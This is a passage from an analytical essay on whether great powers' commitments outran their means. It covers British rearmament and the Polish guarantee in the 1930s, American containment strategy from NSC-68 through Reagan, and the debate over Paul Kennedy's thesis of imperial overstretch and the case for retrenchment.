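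The slow pace left Britain poorly defended when Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia in September 1938. Only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available to defend Britain had the most modern aircraft, and London had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns it needed. At Munich, Chamberlain agreed to let Germany take the Czech border regions. A year later Britain had 39 fighter squadrons, 26 of them with Spitfires and Hurricanes, and a working chain of radar stations. It was also building more aircraft each month than Germany.

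### The guarantee to Poland

The Munich agreement deprived France of the Czech army as a counterweight to Germany, and the French demanded a greater British effort on land. On February 22, 1939, Chamberlain reluctantly agreed to equip the regular army for a European war. German troops occupied Prague in March. On March 28, Chamberlain decided to double the part-time Territorial Army from 13 divisions to 26, most of which would exist only on paper for some time. Three days later, he promised that Britain and France would give Poland all the support in their power if it had to fight for its independence.

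Britain could not defend Poland directly. It had no land route there, Germany could close the Baltic to British ships, and the army was still trying to get two divisions ready to leave for France within three weeks of mobilization. British and French planners expected Germany to overrun Poland, and hoped to restore the country by winning a long war. Only the Soviet Union had a large army near enough to help. Britain and France negotiated with Moscow until August, but Poland would not admit Soviet troops, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead.

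Britain had no means of saving Poland from an invasion, so the promise could protect it only by deterring Germany. The promise also left the Polish government largely free to decide when Britain would have to fight. Germany invaded on September 1, and Britain declared war two days later. By the beginning of October, Britain had more than 150,000 soldiers across the Channel, but Germany and the Soviet Union had almost finished conquering Poland.

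### The fall of Singapore

In June 1940 Germany defeated France and Italy entered the war. Britain now had to face the Italian navy in the Mediterranean without French naval help, and it could no longer spare a main fleet for the Far East. The Chiefs of Staff advised playing for time with Japan and conceding nothing until Britain had to, according to an assessment in *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*.

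In late 1941 Churchill sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* to Singapore, with four destroyers and no aircraft carrier, hoping to deter Japan. On December 10, two days after Japanese troops landed in Malaya, 88 Japanese aircraft attacked the ships and sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, losing four planes. Singapore surrendered on February 15, 1942, and Japan took about 80,000 prisoners.

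Insolvency explains only part of the defeat. The garrison had about 85,000 troops against 36,000 attackers, so poor leadership and training must also have contributed, along with the shortage of tanks and modern aircraft. Better commanders might have held out longer, but the garrison was meant to hold out until the main fleet arrived, and no such fleet was coming.

### The historians' dispute

In 1940 three journalists published *Guilty Men*, which blamed Chamberlain for appeasing Hitler and leaving Britain too weak to fight him. Churchill's memoirs strengthened the charge. From the 1960s, as the archives opened, historians began to describe appeasement as a reasonable response to weakness. The historian Paul Kennedy traced appeasement in British policy back to 1865. He defined it as settling quarrels by admitting and satisfying grievances to avoid an expensive and dangerous war. A country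 has good reason to settle quarrels this way when it has interests all over the world and forces to defend only some of them.

The military advice supports this view. According to Gibbs in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, the Chiefs of Staff substantially backed the appeasement policies, so Chamberlain was not overruling his military advisers. Peden adds that the army could have had more in the time available only if the air force had had less. He thinks ministers would probably have taken greater economic risks in 1938 if they had known war was coming in 1939.

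Historians who consider the failure avoidable answer that Chamberlain could have looked for allies. *The Burden of Imperial Defence and the Continental Commitment Reconsidered* sets out Michael Howard's thesis that the empire gave Britain no strength against Germany and used up forces that Britain needed in Europe. Inskip's priorities are open to much the same objection. The Chiefs of Staff had told the government to find more friends or fewer enemies, and it responded by putting the defense of friends last. Peden himself concedes that the lack of an effective army discouraged potential allies in 1938–39. By saving money on the army, Britain probably lost some of the help it hoped to get from others.

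Graham replies that the allies were not available. Britain, France and the United States had quarreled since 1919, and British intelligence thought the other two were militarily weak. But Graham relies on British archives, which are better evidence of what ministers believed about France and America than of how those countries would have responded to a serious British offer.

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, did not expect concessions to prevent war, and made them to delay it until rearmament had improved the odds. The growth in modern fighter squadrons after Munich shows that the delay was useful, but not that it was the aim, and Inskip's reports suggest that it was only part of the aim. He wrote in February 1938 that by 1942 "the need for great armaments" might have disappeared, which suggests he thought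 war could be avoided. Germany used the extra year too, and acquired Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories.

David Edgerton rejects the premise that Britain was weak. According to a review in Logos, his book *Warfare State* attacks the claim, which he finds in Kennedy and many others, that Britain neglected its arms and so had to appease. Prices fell during the Depression, so flat budgets bought more than they appear to. In *The British military-industrial complex in history*, Edgerton (2008) cites a writer who noticed in 1934 that real defense spending was higher in the early 1930s than in the late 1920s. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* makes a similar case using the navy's aircraft carriers. Britain had seven in 1939, while Japan and the United States had six each. Without its war losses, Britain would have had 11 at the end of 1941 to Japan's eight.

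These figures are good evidence that Britain had not disarmed, but weaker evidence against Inskip, who was counting three enemies. Britain's seven carriers would outnumber Japan's six in the Pacific only if all seven could go there, and Britain also needed carriers in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

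## Did Cold War containment expand means or cut commitments?

British ministers in the 1930s disagreed about how much rearmament their economy could bear. From 1947 American officials had much the same argument over containment, the policy of stopping Soviet expansion while avoiding war with the Soviet Union. The American economy was far larger than Britain's, and some officials concluded that the real limit on arms spending was what voters and Congress would accept.

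Containment began when Britain told Washington in February 1947 that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey against Soviet pressure. President Truman asked Congress to pay instead, and justified the request with a general promise to help free peoples resist subjugation, which became known as the Truman Doctrine. In July the diplomat George Kennan, writing as "X" in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that firm resistance would eventually cause Soviet power to break up or mellow.

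In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), the historian John Lewis Gaddis divided the policies that followed into two types. A symmetrical response meets each challenge where it arises and with the same kind of force. This denies the adversary easy gains but lets it choose the place and the weapon, so the defender needs forces for every case and a budget that can grow to pay for them. An asymmetrical response can use a different place or different means, such as answering military pressure with economic aid. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Gaddis explained that the aim was to keep the initiative over where the contest took place, by what means, and at what cost. This approach suits a government that thinks its means are fixed, though it leaves some challenges unanswered.

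### Lippmann and Kennan in 1947

Lippmann attacked the X article in newspaper columns, which he published that year as *The Cold War*. Kennan had written of applying counterforce at constantly shifting points to match Soviet moves. Lippmann objected that this let Moscow decide where and when the United States would have to act. To keep up, the government would need money and troops it could use anywhere without waiting for Congress, and he thought neither the Constitution nor a market economy would allow that.

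The threatened places also lay close to the Soviet Union and far from the United States, which did not have the infantry to hold them and would have to rely on local governments, many of them weak and all with their own aims. When one got into trouble, Washington would have to support it without knowing how much that would require, or abandon it and lose face. A client that can't defend itself is not a dependable ally in Lippmann's sense, and it adds to the commitments even if planners have counted its army among the means.

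He proposed a settlement in which both the American and Soviet armies would leave a unified, neutral Germany. That would have reduced the commitment through diplomacy, but it needed Soviet consent, and the officials who planned American strategy in 1950 thought a neutral Germany would soon fall under Soviet control. Moscow did withdraw from Austria in 1955 in return for its neutrality, which suggests the idea was plausible, although Austria was much less important than Germany.

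Kennan had meant something closer to Lippmann's view than the article suggested. He counted five centers of industrial and military power: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland and its surroundings, Japan, and the Soviet Union. Only the Soviet Union was hostile, so the essential task was to keep it from gaining control of any of the others. He thought the danger in Western Europe and Japan was mainly political, and that economic recovery would do more than armies to meet it. *Beyond the American Century* concludes that both men wanted selective containment and that their quarrel came from ambiguities in Kennan's writing. But Kennan was not perfectly selective. Reason's *Foreign Policy* (1983), a hostile review of Gaddis's book, pointed out that he had called for American military intervention in Greece, which was not one of the five centers.

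Truman's budgets left little room for anything broader. In May 1948 he capped military spending for fiscal year 1950 at $15 billion. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin the next month, but when Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for $16.9 billion that December, Truman refused. A week earlier, Truman had approved NSC 20/4, a strategy paper that reflected Kennan's views (reproduced in Drew 1994, *NSC-68*). It listed "inadequate or excessive armament or foreign aid expenditures" among the internal dangers to American security.

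### The case that means are elastic

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists took power in China that autumn. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of strategy. Paul Nitze, who had just succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff, led the review. The resulting report, NSC-68, reached Truman in April.

Nitze's group admitted that the United States was insolvent in Lippmann's sense. They found "a sharp disparity between our actual military strength and our commitments", and warned that containment without superior strength was "no more than a policy of bluff". They considered four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, attacking the Soviet Union, or rapidly building up strength.

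NSC-68 conceded that withdrawal appeared to bring commitments into line with means by reducing the commitments. But it argued that if the United States withdrew, the Soviet Union would probably dominate most of Europe and Asia and gain more resources than the Americans had. The United States would have fewer commitments but would be less secure, because it would face a much stronger opponent without its allies. This is a good argument against giving up an industrial region such as Western Europe. It is much weaker for a poor country whose loss would hardly change the balance of power, but NSC-68 made no such distinction and held that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere.

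The rest of the case was economic. In 1949 the United States produced $250 billion in goods and services and the Soviet Union about $65 billion. The Soviet Union already put nearly 40 percent of its resources into arms and investment, and Nitze's group thought it could not go much above 50 percent. The United States put in about 20 percent and could exceed 50 percent in an emergency. It made almost four times as much steel as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet armed forces used nearly twice as much steel as the American ones.

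The American economy was also running below capacity. About 4.75 million people were out of work in March 1950, compared with 670,000 in 1944, and industrial production had fallen by 10 percent in under two years. NSC-68 forecast that output could soon reach $300 billion a year if activity picked up, which would let the government pay for the buildup out of growth without lowering anyone's standard of living. The precedent was the Second World War, when the government increased its annual use of resources by $60–65 billion (at 1939 prices) between 1939 and 1944, and personal consumption still rose by about a fifth.

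The report did not include a cost estimate, because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy first. Nitze privately estimated $40 billion a year, about three times the existing budget of $13 billion. On those figures, defense spending would rise by $27 billion and output by about $50 billion, leaving $23 billion of that growth for everything else.

The calculation works only while there are idle workers and factories. Once they are busy, each additional tank displaces something that consumers or other industries wanted. Even when there is slack, the government could put the unemployed to work on houses or schools instead. Leon Keyserling, the economist who advised Truman and supplied much of the confidence behind the argument, would have preferred to spend the money on civilian programs. NSC-68 recommended higher taxes and cuts to other federal spending.

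NSC 68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", Acheson later wrote, which was a reason to make the Soviet danger look large. Nitze denied that it was a work of advocacy. Kennan and another Soviet specialist, Charles Bohlen, thought it exaggerated how much Moscow wanted to expand. Bohlen believed that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding their satellites, and then about spreading communism. The military estimates were inflated too. The CIA credited the Soviet Union with 175 combat-ready divisions, but intelligence analysts later found that a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest had little more than officers and specialists, which together amounted to roughly 90 full divisions.

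### Korea and the first test

Truman sent NSC-68 back in April without approving it and asked what it would cost. In June North Korea invaded South Korea, and by September officials had drawn up programs costing $35.3 billion in the first year and $63.4 billion by 1953. Truman approved the report's conclusions that month. After China entered the war in the autumn, the Pentagon moved the target date for the new forces from 1954 to 1952.

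The table shows what governments actually spent, in the money of the time, rounded from federal budget records.

| Fiscal year | Defense spending | Approximate share of output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $14 billion | 5% | Truman before Korea |
| 1953 | $53 billion | 14% | Korean War buildup |
| 1956 | $43 billion | 10% | New Look |
| 1961 | $50 billion | 9% | Start of flexible response |
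| 1965 | $51 billion | 7% | Before the main Vietnam buildup |
| 1968 | $82 billion | 9% | Height of the Vietnam War |
| 1979 | $116 billion | 4.5% | After Vietnam and détente |
| 1986 | $273 billion | 6% | Reagan buildup |

Keyserling warned in December 1950 that the new programs would require cutting production of cars and other metal consumer goods by 60 percent or more and housing by over a third, and that the government would need price and wage controls. He still expected total consumption in 1952 to be within 10 percent of its 1950 level.

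The economy did better than that. Real output grew by more than a quarter between 1949 and 1953, and total consumption rose in every year of the war. Consumer prices rose nearly 8 percent in 1951, but inflation then subsided. Nitze later said that borrowing to pay for the buildup had caused persistent inflation, but that explanation fits the record poorly. The government raised taxes sharply, ran a surplus in fiscal 1951, and kept its deficits below 2 percent of output in the next two years.

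These results support NSC-68's economics, although the buildup was smaller than Keyserling had assumed. He had expected security programs to reach 25 percent of output, but defense spending peaked at about 14 percent. The country was also at war, which made taxes and controls easier to accept.

Even so, the extra money did not make a fully symmetrical strategy solvent. The plan that Truman approved in December 1950 stated that the new forces would not be enough to defeat attacks wherever Moscow chose to launch them around the Soviet border. An earlier draft warned that trying to defeat very large attacks of this kind would drain American strength without ever involving the Soviet Union directly. With this warning, the officials in charge of the buildup came close to what Lippmann had said in 1947.

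### What the New Look left uncovered

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, believed that years of spending on this scale would bring inflation or permanent controls, and so damage the society the forces were protecting. His New Look relied on nuclear weapons, allied troops and covert action instead of large American ground forces. The army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 by the end of the decade. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the country would depend on a great capacity to retaliate "by means and at places of our own choosing".

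Eisenhower had a better reason than Truman to treat means as fixed. Unemployment was below 3 percent when he took office, so the economy had little idle capacity. Truman had held to his spending ceiling in 1949 while millions were looking for work.

The New Look gave the United States no good way to respond to small attacks. NSC-68 had warned that a government without local forces must react "totally to a limited extension of Soviet control" or hardly react at all. In 1954 Vietnamese communists besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and Eisenhower decided against intervening. In 1956 he did nothing to stop Soviet troops from crushing a revolt in Hungary. When China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, his administration hinted at using nuclear weapons to protect places with almost no value to the United States.

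The hints may have worked, since China did not take the islands. But the threat became harder to believe as the Soviet Union gained the ability to strike American cities. Nitze's group had predicted this in 1950, concluding that the net benefit of American nuclear forces would eventually decline toward zero. The New Look saved several percent of national output each year, but it relied on nobody launching an attack that was too large to ignore but didn't justify a nuclear war.

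Eisenhower could answer that nobody did, and that he had kept the country out of another Korea. He might also have said that large ground forces would tempt a president to use them.

### Flexible response and Vietnam

John F. Kennedy wanted more choices than nuclear war or retreat. His strategy of flexible response added ground forces, airlift and units trained to fight guerrillas, so that the United States could meet an attack at whatever level it came. Cost still mattered, and Witteried's *A Strategy of Flexible Response* listed "dollars" as one of the four elements of American strategy, along with foreign policy, deterrence and defense. But Kennedy's economic advisers believed, as Keyserling had, that the economy was running below its potential and that the government could help it expand. Unemployment of nearly 7 percent in 1961 supported their view.

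In Vietnam, the strategy depended on a weak client, as Lippmann had feared. South Vietnam's government could not defeat the insurgency with American advisers and money, so President Lyndon Johnson sent troops, whose numbers passed 500,000 in 1968. North Vietnam could match many of his increases by sending more soldiers south, or avoid battle when its losses grew too high. The means needed to meet the commitment therefore depended largely on decisions in Hanoi, and American planners could expand their own means without learning how much would be enough.

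The economy no longer had much slack either. Unemployment fell below 4 percent in 1966 while Johnson was expanding social programs. He did not get a general tax increase through Congress until 1968, and inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to more than 5 percent in 1969. Early in 1968 the generals asked for another 206,000 troops. Johnson turned most of the request down, since meeting it would have meant calling up reserves and asking for still more money.

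Johnson ran short of idle capacity and of people willing to pay taxes or be drafted for a war that seemed to have no end, though the United States had not physically run out of resources. Defense took about 9 percent of output in 1968, well below the 14 percent of 1953. NSC-68 had recognized that the limit depended less on what the country could produce than on how it chose to use that output. It expected the government to win public support by explaining the danger, but did not say what to do if the public heard the explanation and disagreed.

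### From the Nixon Doctrine to Reagan

Richard Nixon inherited the Vietnam War, inflation and domestic unrest. In 1969 he announced what became the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would keep its treaties and its nuclear guarantee, but an ally facing other kinds of attack would have to provide most of the soldiers. He also opened relations with China and pursued détente, an easing of tension with the Soviet Union through arms control and trade. Megan Reiss argues in *Strategic Retrenchment and Renewal in the American Experience* (Feaver, 2014) that Nixon turned the pressure to cut back into an opportunity to increase American power. Because China was no longer a likely enemy in a major war, American forces had fewer threats to prepare for.

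This approach depended on allies who could fight and on clients who stayed in power. South Vietnam collapsed in 1975, after Congress had reduced its aid. The shah of Iran, whom Nixon had armed to protect American interests in the Persian Gulf, lost his throne in 1979, and the United States had few forces nearby to take over that role.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter promised to defend the Gulf by force if necessary and increased military spending. Ronald Reagan increased it much further, setting off a debate about whether the cost would hasten American decline. A Cato Institute paper described the result as a "crisis of solvency", in which the country's objectives exceeded its willingness to pay for them. The paper dismissed as an "abstract proposition" the reply that the economy could in principle support more spending. The Vietnam War had prompted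 much the same objection to NSC-68.

### Do economic beliefs explain the changes?

Gaddis thought the swings owed more to changes inside the United States, especially in each administration's beliefs about the economy, than to anything the Soviet Union did. The events of 1948–50 give his view mixed support. The Berlin blockade did not persuade Truman to raise his ceiling on defense spending while he believed the country could not afford it. In April 1950 NSC-68 argued that it could, but he did not spend the money until after the invasion of Korea. The increase seems to have required both the new economic argument and an outside shock. However, a war that was already killing American soldiers was a much stronger shock than a blockade, and Truman might have paid for it whatever his advisers thought about growth.

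After 1950, events explain defense spending better than presidents' economic beliefs do. The defense budget fell in Eisenhower's first years, but the Korean War ended six months after he took office, and any president would have spent less. Under Kennedy and Johnson, defense took a smaller share of output until the escalation in Vietnam, even though both had advisers who thought the country's means could expand. Defense's share was also falling in 1971, when Nixon called himself a Keynesian, a believer in using government spending to keep the economy at full employment. Reagan campaigned against big government and then ran large deficits to pay for arms.

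Presidents' beliefs about the economy explain more about what they bought than about how much they spent. Eisenhower and Kennedy spent similar amounts, but Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons and Kennedy wanted more ways to fight without them.

The two types are also less distinct in practice than in theory. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Strategy*, a doctrinal manual, notes that most real strategies mix symmetrical and asymmetrical elements, and Feaver and his co-authors think every president since the early twentieth century has cut back in some places while expanding in others. In the phase attributed to Kennan, for example, Truman spent within narrow limits and concentrated on European recovery, as Kennan wished, but he also issued a doctrine in universal terms. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* doubts that Kennan's theory was as influential at crucial moments as people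 now assume. Gaddis acknowledged in the Hoover Institution essay that the climate in which he first wrote had led him to see more discontinuity than consistency.

Reagan is the hardest president to classify as a symmetrical or asymmetrical strategist. He expanded means, as in symmetrical containment, but put much of the pressure where the United States was strongest, in technology and wealth. According to the summary on the College of Europe's *Strategies of Containment* page, Gaddis's later edition credits him with combining the strengths of both approaches more effectively than any other Cold War president. Carter is the next hardest to classify, and a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly suggested that the book gave him, and to some extent Reagan, too little space.

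Defense spending did not fall all the way back either. Eisenhower cut it from its Korean War peak, but its share of output in 1956 was still about twice what it had been under Truman before the war. The large and lasting change came in 1950, when the United States expanded its means. Later governments mostly argued about how much of the expansion to keep.

Presidents who wanted to save money seldom did so by giving up commitments. Eisenhower signed defense treaties with South Korea and Taiwan and joined an alliance for Southeast Asia. Nixon promised to honor every treaty he had inherited. The clearest case of a president ending a formal commitment came when Carter terminated the treaty with Taiwan to establish full relations with China. The termination took effect on January 1, 1980, and about three weeks later Carter committed the United States to defending the Persian Gulf.

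## Do excessive commitments cause a great power's decline?

Reagan's military buildup revived an older worry that a great power's commitments might slowly weaken the economy that pays for them. The best-known version of this worry is in the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries of economic change and war. Kennedy warned that the United States ran the risk of "imperial overstretch", meaning that it had more interests and obligations than it could defend at once.

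By that definition, a country is overstretched whenever its commitments exceed its means. Kennedy also believed that excessive commitments can reduce those means, so that a country that tries to meet them all falls further behind its rivals. The debate over his book often treated these two claims as one, but a country can be badly overcommitted without any harm to its economy.

### How commitments could erode means

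In Kennedy's account, economies grow at different rates, so the leading power's share of world output can fall even while it gets richer. It keeps the obligations it took on when it was stronger, and these cost more to defend as its rivals become able to afford larger forces. It therefore spends more on its military, which draws money, scientists and skilled workers away from factories, research and education. The economy then grows more slowly, taxes rise, factions quarrel over spending, and the country is even less able to pay for its obligations.

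Suppose the leading power's economy is 100 units and grows by 2 percent a year, while its rival's is 50 units and grows by 4 percent. Both spend 6 percent of output on their militaries, so the leader outspends the rival two to one. After 20 years the leader's economy is about 149 units and the rival's about 110. If the rival still spends 6 percent, the leader must spend 8.8 percent to keep its two-to-one advantage. If the extra 2.8 percent of output comes from investment that would have earned 10 percent a year, the leader's growth falls by about 0.3 points, to 1.7 percent.

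In this example, uneven growth is enough to open a Lippmann gap. The erosion is small next to the 2-point difference in growth that opened the gap. It would be larger if the military took a much bigger share of output or hired most of the country's best engineers, and it would disappear if the government took the money from consumption instead.

### Habsburg Spain and Edwardian Britain

Spain under the Habsburgs fits both claims fairly well. Its rulers fought France, the Ottoman Empire, German Protestants and Dutch rebels, often several of them at once. In *Is America Falling Behind?*, a 1988 interview in American Heritage, Kennedy said Charles V was always short of cash because he could not tax effectively and most aristocrats were exempt. He hired mercenaries and borrowed to pay them, and both were expensive. His son Philip II defaulted four times despite silver from the Americas. By Philip's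 death in 1598, Kennedy calculated, interest took about two-thirds of the crown's revenue.

But the same wars might have done less damage under a better financial system. The Spectator's review of Kennedy's book pointed out that Britain, at the height of the Seven Years War in the mid-eighteenth century, had 120 ships, paid more than 200,000 soldiers and subsidized Prussia. Britain could fund this through its money markets and growing revenues. Long supply lines and a thinly spread navy were a large part of its trouble in America a few years later. The reviewer called this overstretch too, which shows how loosely the term can be used.

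Edwardian Britain had more commitments than it could meet, but it is weak evidence that commitments erode a power's means. Around 1900, other countries were taking over its markets and building up their forces, while its navy still had to plan for war in half a dozen seas. But British military spending was not large enough to explain the lost markets. Reviewing Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* in The New York Review of Books, Kennedy himself noted that the government's share of national output was under 10 percent, and that the budget was in surplus except during the Boer War. With total government spending that low, building battleships is unlikely to have left industry short of resources. Friedberg put more weight on a comfortable public that saw no need to change its schools, factories or free-trade policy.

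### Why the book struck home

On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. The book came out weeks later, according to The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009). In November, the Los Angeles Times' *An 'East of Suez' Debate to Define U.S. Commitments* already argued that the crash and fear of war in the Persian Gulf had drawn attention to the gap between American resources and commitments.

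Large budget and trade deficits had also turned the United States from the world's biggest creditor into its biggest debtor in seven years. Kennedy stressed this in 1988 when he reviewed a government commission's report on long-term strategy for The New York Review of Books. The commission expected defense spending to stay at 6 to 7 percent of national output, wanted to keep the existing worldwide military posture, and hoped that advanced weapons would make up for any shortfall. Kennedy complained that it had not considered whether some obligations, such as those in Korea, still made sense.

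The U.S. military buildup increased spending far more than it increased the size of the forces. The defense budget had nearly tripled since the late 1970s, but the number of people on active duty had risen by only 5 percent. Reagan's first administration spent over 75 percent more on new aircraft than Carter's but got only 9 percent more planes. About 520,000 American service members were abroad in 1985, more than the British Empire had stationed overseas in peacetime at its height.

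According to *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (Porter 2015), Kennedy wrote the section on America at his publisher's request, and it took up 38 of the book's 698 pages. It was milder than many readers supposed. Kennedy thought Soviet problems were probably much worse than American ones. He doubted that the United States would have to defend all its interests at the same time and without allies, and he expected it to remain a very significant power even as its relative position declined.

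### The replies

Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, called the alarm the fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s. Earlier waves had followed shocks such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the oil embargo of 1973, and the United States had recovered each time. That record is a reason for caution about the fifth prediction, but Huntington also gave a reason to discount it when he wrote that declinists "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2026). If warnings lead governments to correct their mistakes, a failed prediction may have been useful, but the theory behind it becomes very hard to test.

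The political scientist Joseph Nye attacked the starting point of the comparison. In American Heritage's *Are We Really Going the Way of the British Empire?*, an interview from 1991, he gave rough figures for the American share of world output:

| Year | American share of world output |
|---|---|
| 1938 | about 25% |
| 1945 | perhaps 50% |
| 1950 | about 35% |
| 1975 | about 23% |
| 1990 | about 23% |

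Nye argues that America's share of world output was unusually high in 1945 because the Second World War had temporarily ruined its competitors. The share fell as they recovered, then leveled off near the prewar figure, so anyone who measures from 1945 mistakes a return to normal for a collapse.

This is a strong argument against continuing decline, but it does little to show that American strategy was solvent. The United States took on most of its Cold War alliances while its share of world output was abnormally high. If that share was bound to fall, the country had matched its commitments to means it could not expect to keep. Kennedy made this point himself when he wrote that American obligations were about as large as a quarter-century earlier, when the country's share was much larger.

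Nye had better grounds for thinking America could manage the gap between its commitments and its means. Germany was overtaking Edwardian Britain economically and militarily, whereas America's military rival was in economic trouble and its main economic rivals, Japan and Western Europe, were its allies. He also thought Kennedy and others neglected "soft power", the ability to attract other countries and form coalitions, which can supply means that don't appear in a defense budget. Kennedy replied that no two great powers are alike, and that many Edwardians had offered equally true reasons why Britain was not like Spain.

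Huntington and Nye both denied that defense was the main reason for low American investment. Huntington blamed "consumerism, not militarism". Private consumption was about ten times as large as defense spending, so a modest cut in consumption could have paid for a great deal of investment. Nye blamed the refusal to pay taxes. Government took about 31 percent of output in the United States but close to 44 percent in Britain and France, and he said Americans had "the wallet, but not the will". Kennedy partly agreed, since he wanted the country to give up its "credit-card way of life" as well as unproductive government spending.

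### Does military spending slow growth?

Economists have found mixed evidence for the effect in cross-country data. Ron Smith found in *Military Expenditure and Investment in OECD Countries* (1980) that, among rich countries between 1954 and 1973, each additional percentage point of output spent on the military went with roughly one percentage point less spent on investment, as Kennedy's mechanism requires. But Japan and West Germany, which spent little on defense and invested heavily, were also rebuilding after a war and catching up with American technology, which may explain their high investment.

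Emile Benoit had reported the opposite for 44 developing countries between 1950 and 1965, among which those with heavier defense burdens tended to grow faster. The direction of causation is doubtful here too, because a country that is growing fast or receiving a lot of foreign aid can afford more weapons. Paul Dunne and Nan Tian surveyed nearly 170 studies in 2013 and concluded that the evidence leaned toward a harmful effect on growth, especially in studies that included post-Cold War data.

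Even if defense spending harms growth, the effect may be small. If the United States had moved 3 percent of its output from defense to investment every year from 1950 to 1975, and the investment had earned 10 percent, its economy would have been about 8 percent larger at the end. On Nye's figures, its share of world output in 1975 would have been a little over 24 percent instead of 23. The recovery of Europe and Japan would still have accounted for nearly all of the fall from 35 percent. The American economy also grew faster in the 1960s than in the 1970s, although defense took a much bigger share of output then, which is evidence against a large effect.

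Military spending may understate the burden of defense commitments if scientists and engineers are the scarce resource. In 1988 over 65 percent of federal research money went to defense and 0.2 percent to industrial development, according to The New York Review of Books. But military research had also helped to create jet airliners, computers and the forerunner of the internet, so the civilian economy gained something from it.

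The Soviet Union is a harder test because its military burden was far heavier. Even the disputed estimates from the 1970s mostly put that burden well above the American one, in an economy perhaps half the size. Kennedy's retrospective essay, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (2023), described the late Soviet armed forces as starving domestic industry of resources. Yet Soviet planners had kept both investment and arms spending high, mostly at the expense of consumers. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that growth fell mainly because each additional unit of capital produced less and less. They found only tentative evidence that defense contributed. The arms burden probably made a failing economic system worse, but central planning would have remained even with a smaller army.

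### After the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, while Japan's long boom was ending. Kennedy admits that his book might have been poorly timed if it had appeared that year. Early in 1991 he compared the American war against Iraq to the distant interventions of Philip IV of Spain. Unlike Philip, the United States had allies who paid most of the war's cost, about $54 billion of $61 billion.

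American defense spending fell from about 6 percent of output in 1986 to about 3 percent in 2000. The economy boomed and the federal budget went into surplus, as Kennedy's mechanism would predict, though much of this was due to computers and the internet. RAND's *The New U.S. Strategic Debate* (1994) describes an isolationist school that wanted to go further. It believed Cold War commitments had eroded American wealth and wanted to end the country's main alliance obligations in Europe and Asia.

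Successive US governments added commitments instead. They extended NATO's guarantee to countries on Russia's border, intervened in the Balkans, and later fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. With no strong rival, the United States could do much of this cheaply at first. CSBA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the country had enjoyed military dominance at "bargain-basement prices". Responsible Statecraft's *How to close the ever-expanding chasm between US power and commitments* argues that surplus power encourages new commitments. It cites Madeleine Albright, later secretary of state, who asked General Colin Powell what the point was of having such a superb military if the country couldn't use it. A government that builds up its forces to meet its existing commitments may therefore take on new ones that again exceed its means.

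The argument had returned by 2012, after a financial crisis and a decade of war. In *The Risks of Ignoring Strategic Insolvency*, Mazarr (2012) predicted that American strategy would become unsustainable within five to ten years. He listed five pressures: government debt, more assertive regional powers, a shrinking military lead, weak nonmilitary tools, and a public with less patience for foreign ventures. He added that this was "not an argument about 'decline' as such". Most of these pressures would make a strategy insolvent even if the economy did well.

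His budget warnings were partly right. Federal debt approached 100 percent of output around 2020, as he had thought possible. He also cited an estimate that interest payments would exceed $800 billion in 2020, but they came to only about $345 billion because interest rates stayed low. They passed $800 billion in 2024. By then defense spending was only about 3 percent of output, so foreign commitments can explain only part of the debt.

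The American share of world output has not fallen much either. At market exchange rates it was about a quarter in both 1990 and the early 2020s. Over the same period China's share rose from under 2 percent to about 17 percent, and Japan's fell to about 4 percent from a peak of nearly 18 percent in the mid-1990s. Lippmann counted dependable allies as part of a country's power, so by his measure the American position worsened even though the country's own share held up. Porter judges that Kennedy was "wrong on many things, but right on the main point", the gradual loss of an exceptional lead. That verdict is fair to Kennedy's account of uneven growth, but it doesn't establish that American commitments caused the loss.

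The choice of remedy depends partly on which claim is true. Mazarr wanted a less ambitious strategy, while Brands and Edelman favored a military buildup. If commitments seriously eroded means, the buildup would be self-defeating in the long run. That danger looks small when American defense spending is 3 percent of output, half the share of 1986. But the missile shortage of 2026 shows that a country can spend a modest share of its income on defense and still be overcommitted. Mazarr's doubt that Americans would pay for the buildup is a better objection, since they disliked taxes and more of them thought the country spent too much on defense than too little.

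## Does cutting commitments restore a declining power?

A country that will not pay for a buildup can retrench, which usually means cutting its commitments. In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) challenged the common view that retrenchment demoralizes allies and invites attack. They found that declining great powers had often retrenched since 1870, and that it had often worked.

The two political scientists define retrenchment as deliberately reducing the overall cost of a country's foreign policy. This definition covers several policies that have very different effects on a Lippmann gap.

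### What each kind of cut does to the gap

The state in the earlier example has 9 units of power and commitments that would require 5, 4 and 3 units if it had to meet them all at once.

| Policy | Means | Commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 12 | Gap of 3 |
| Leave the region behind the 3-unit commitment | 9 | 9 | No gap, but no reserve |
| Get an ally to supply 3 units | 12 | 12 | No gap, but no reserve |
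| Settle with the rival behind the 5-unit commitment | 9 | 7 | Surplus of 2 |
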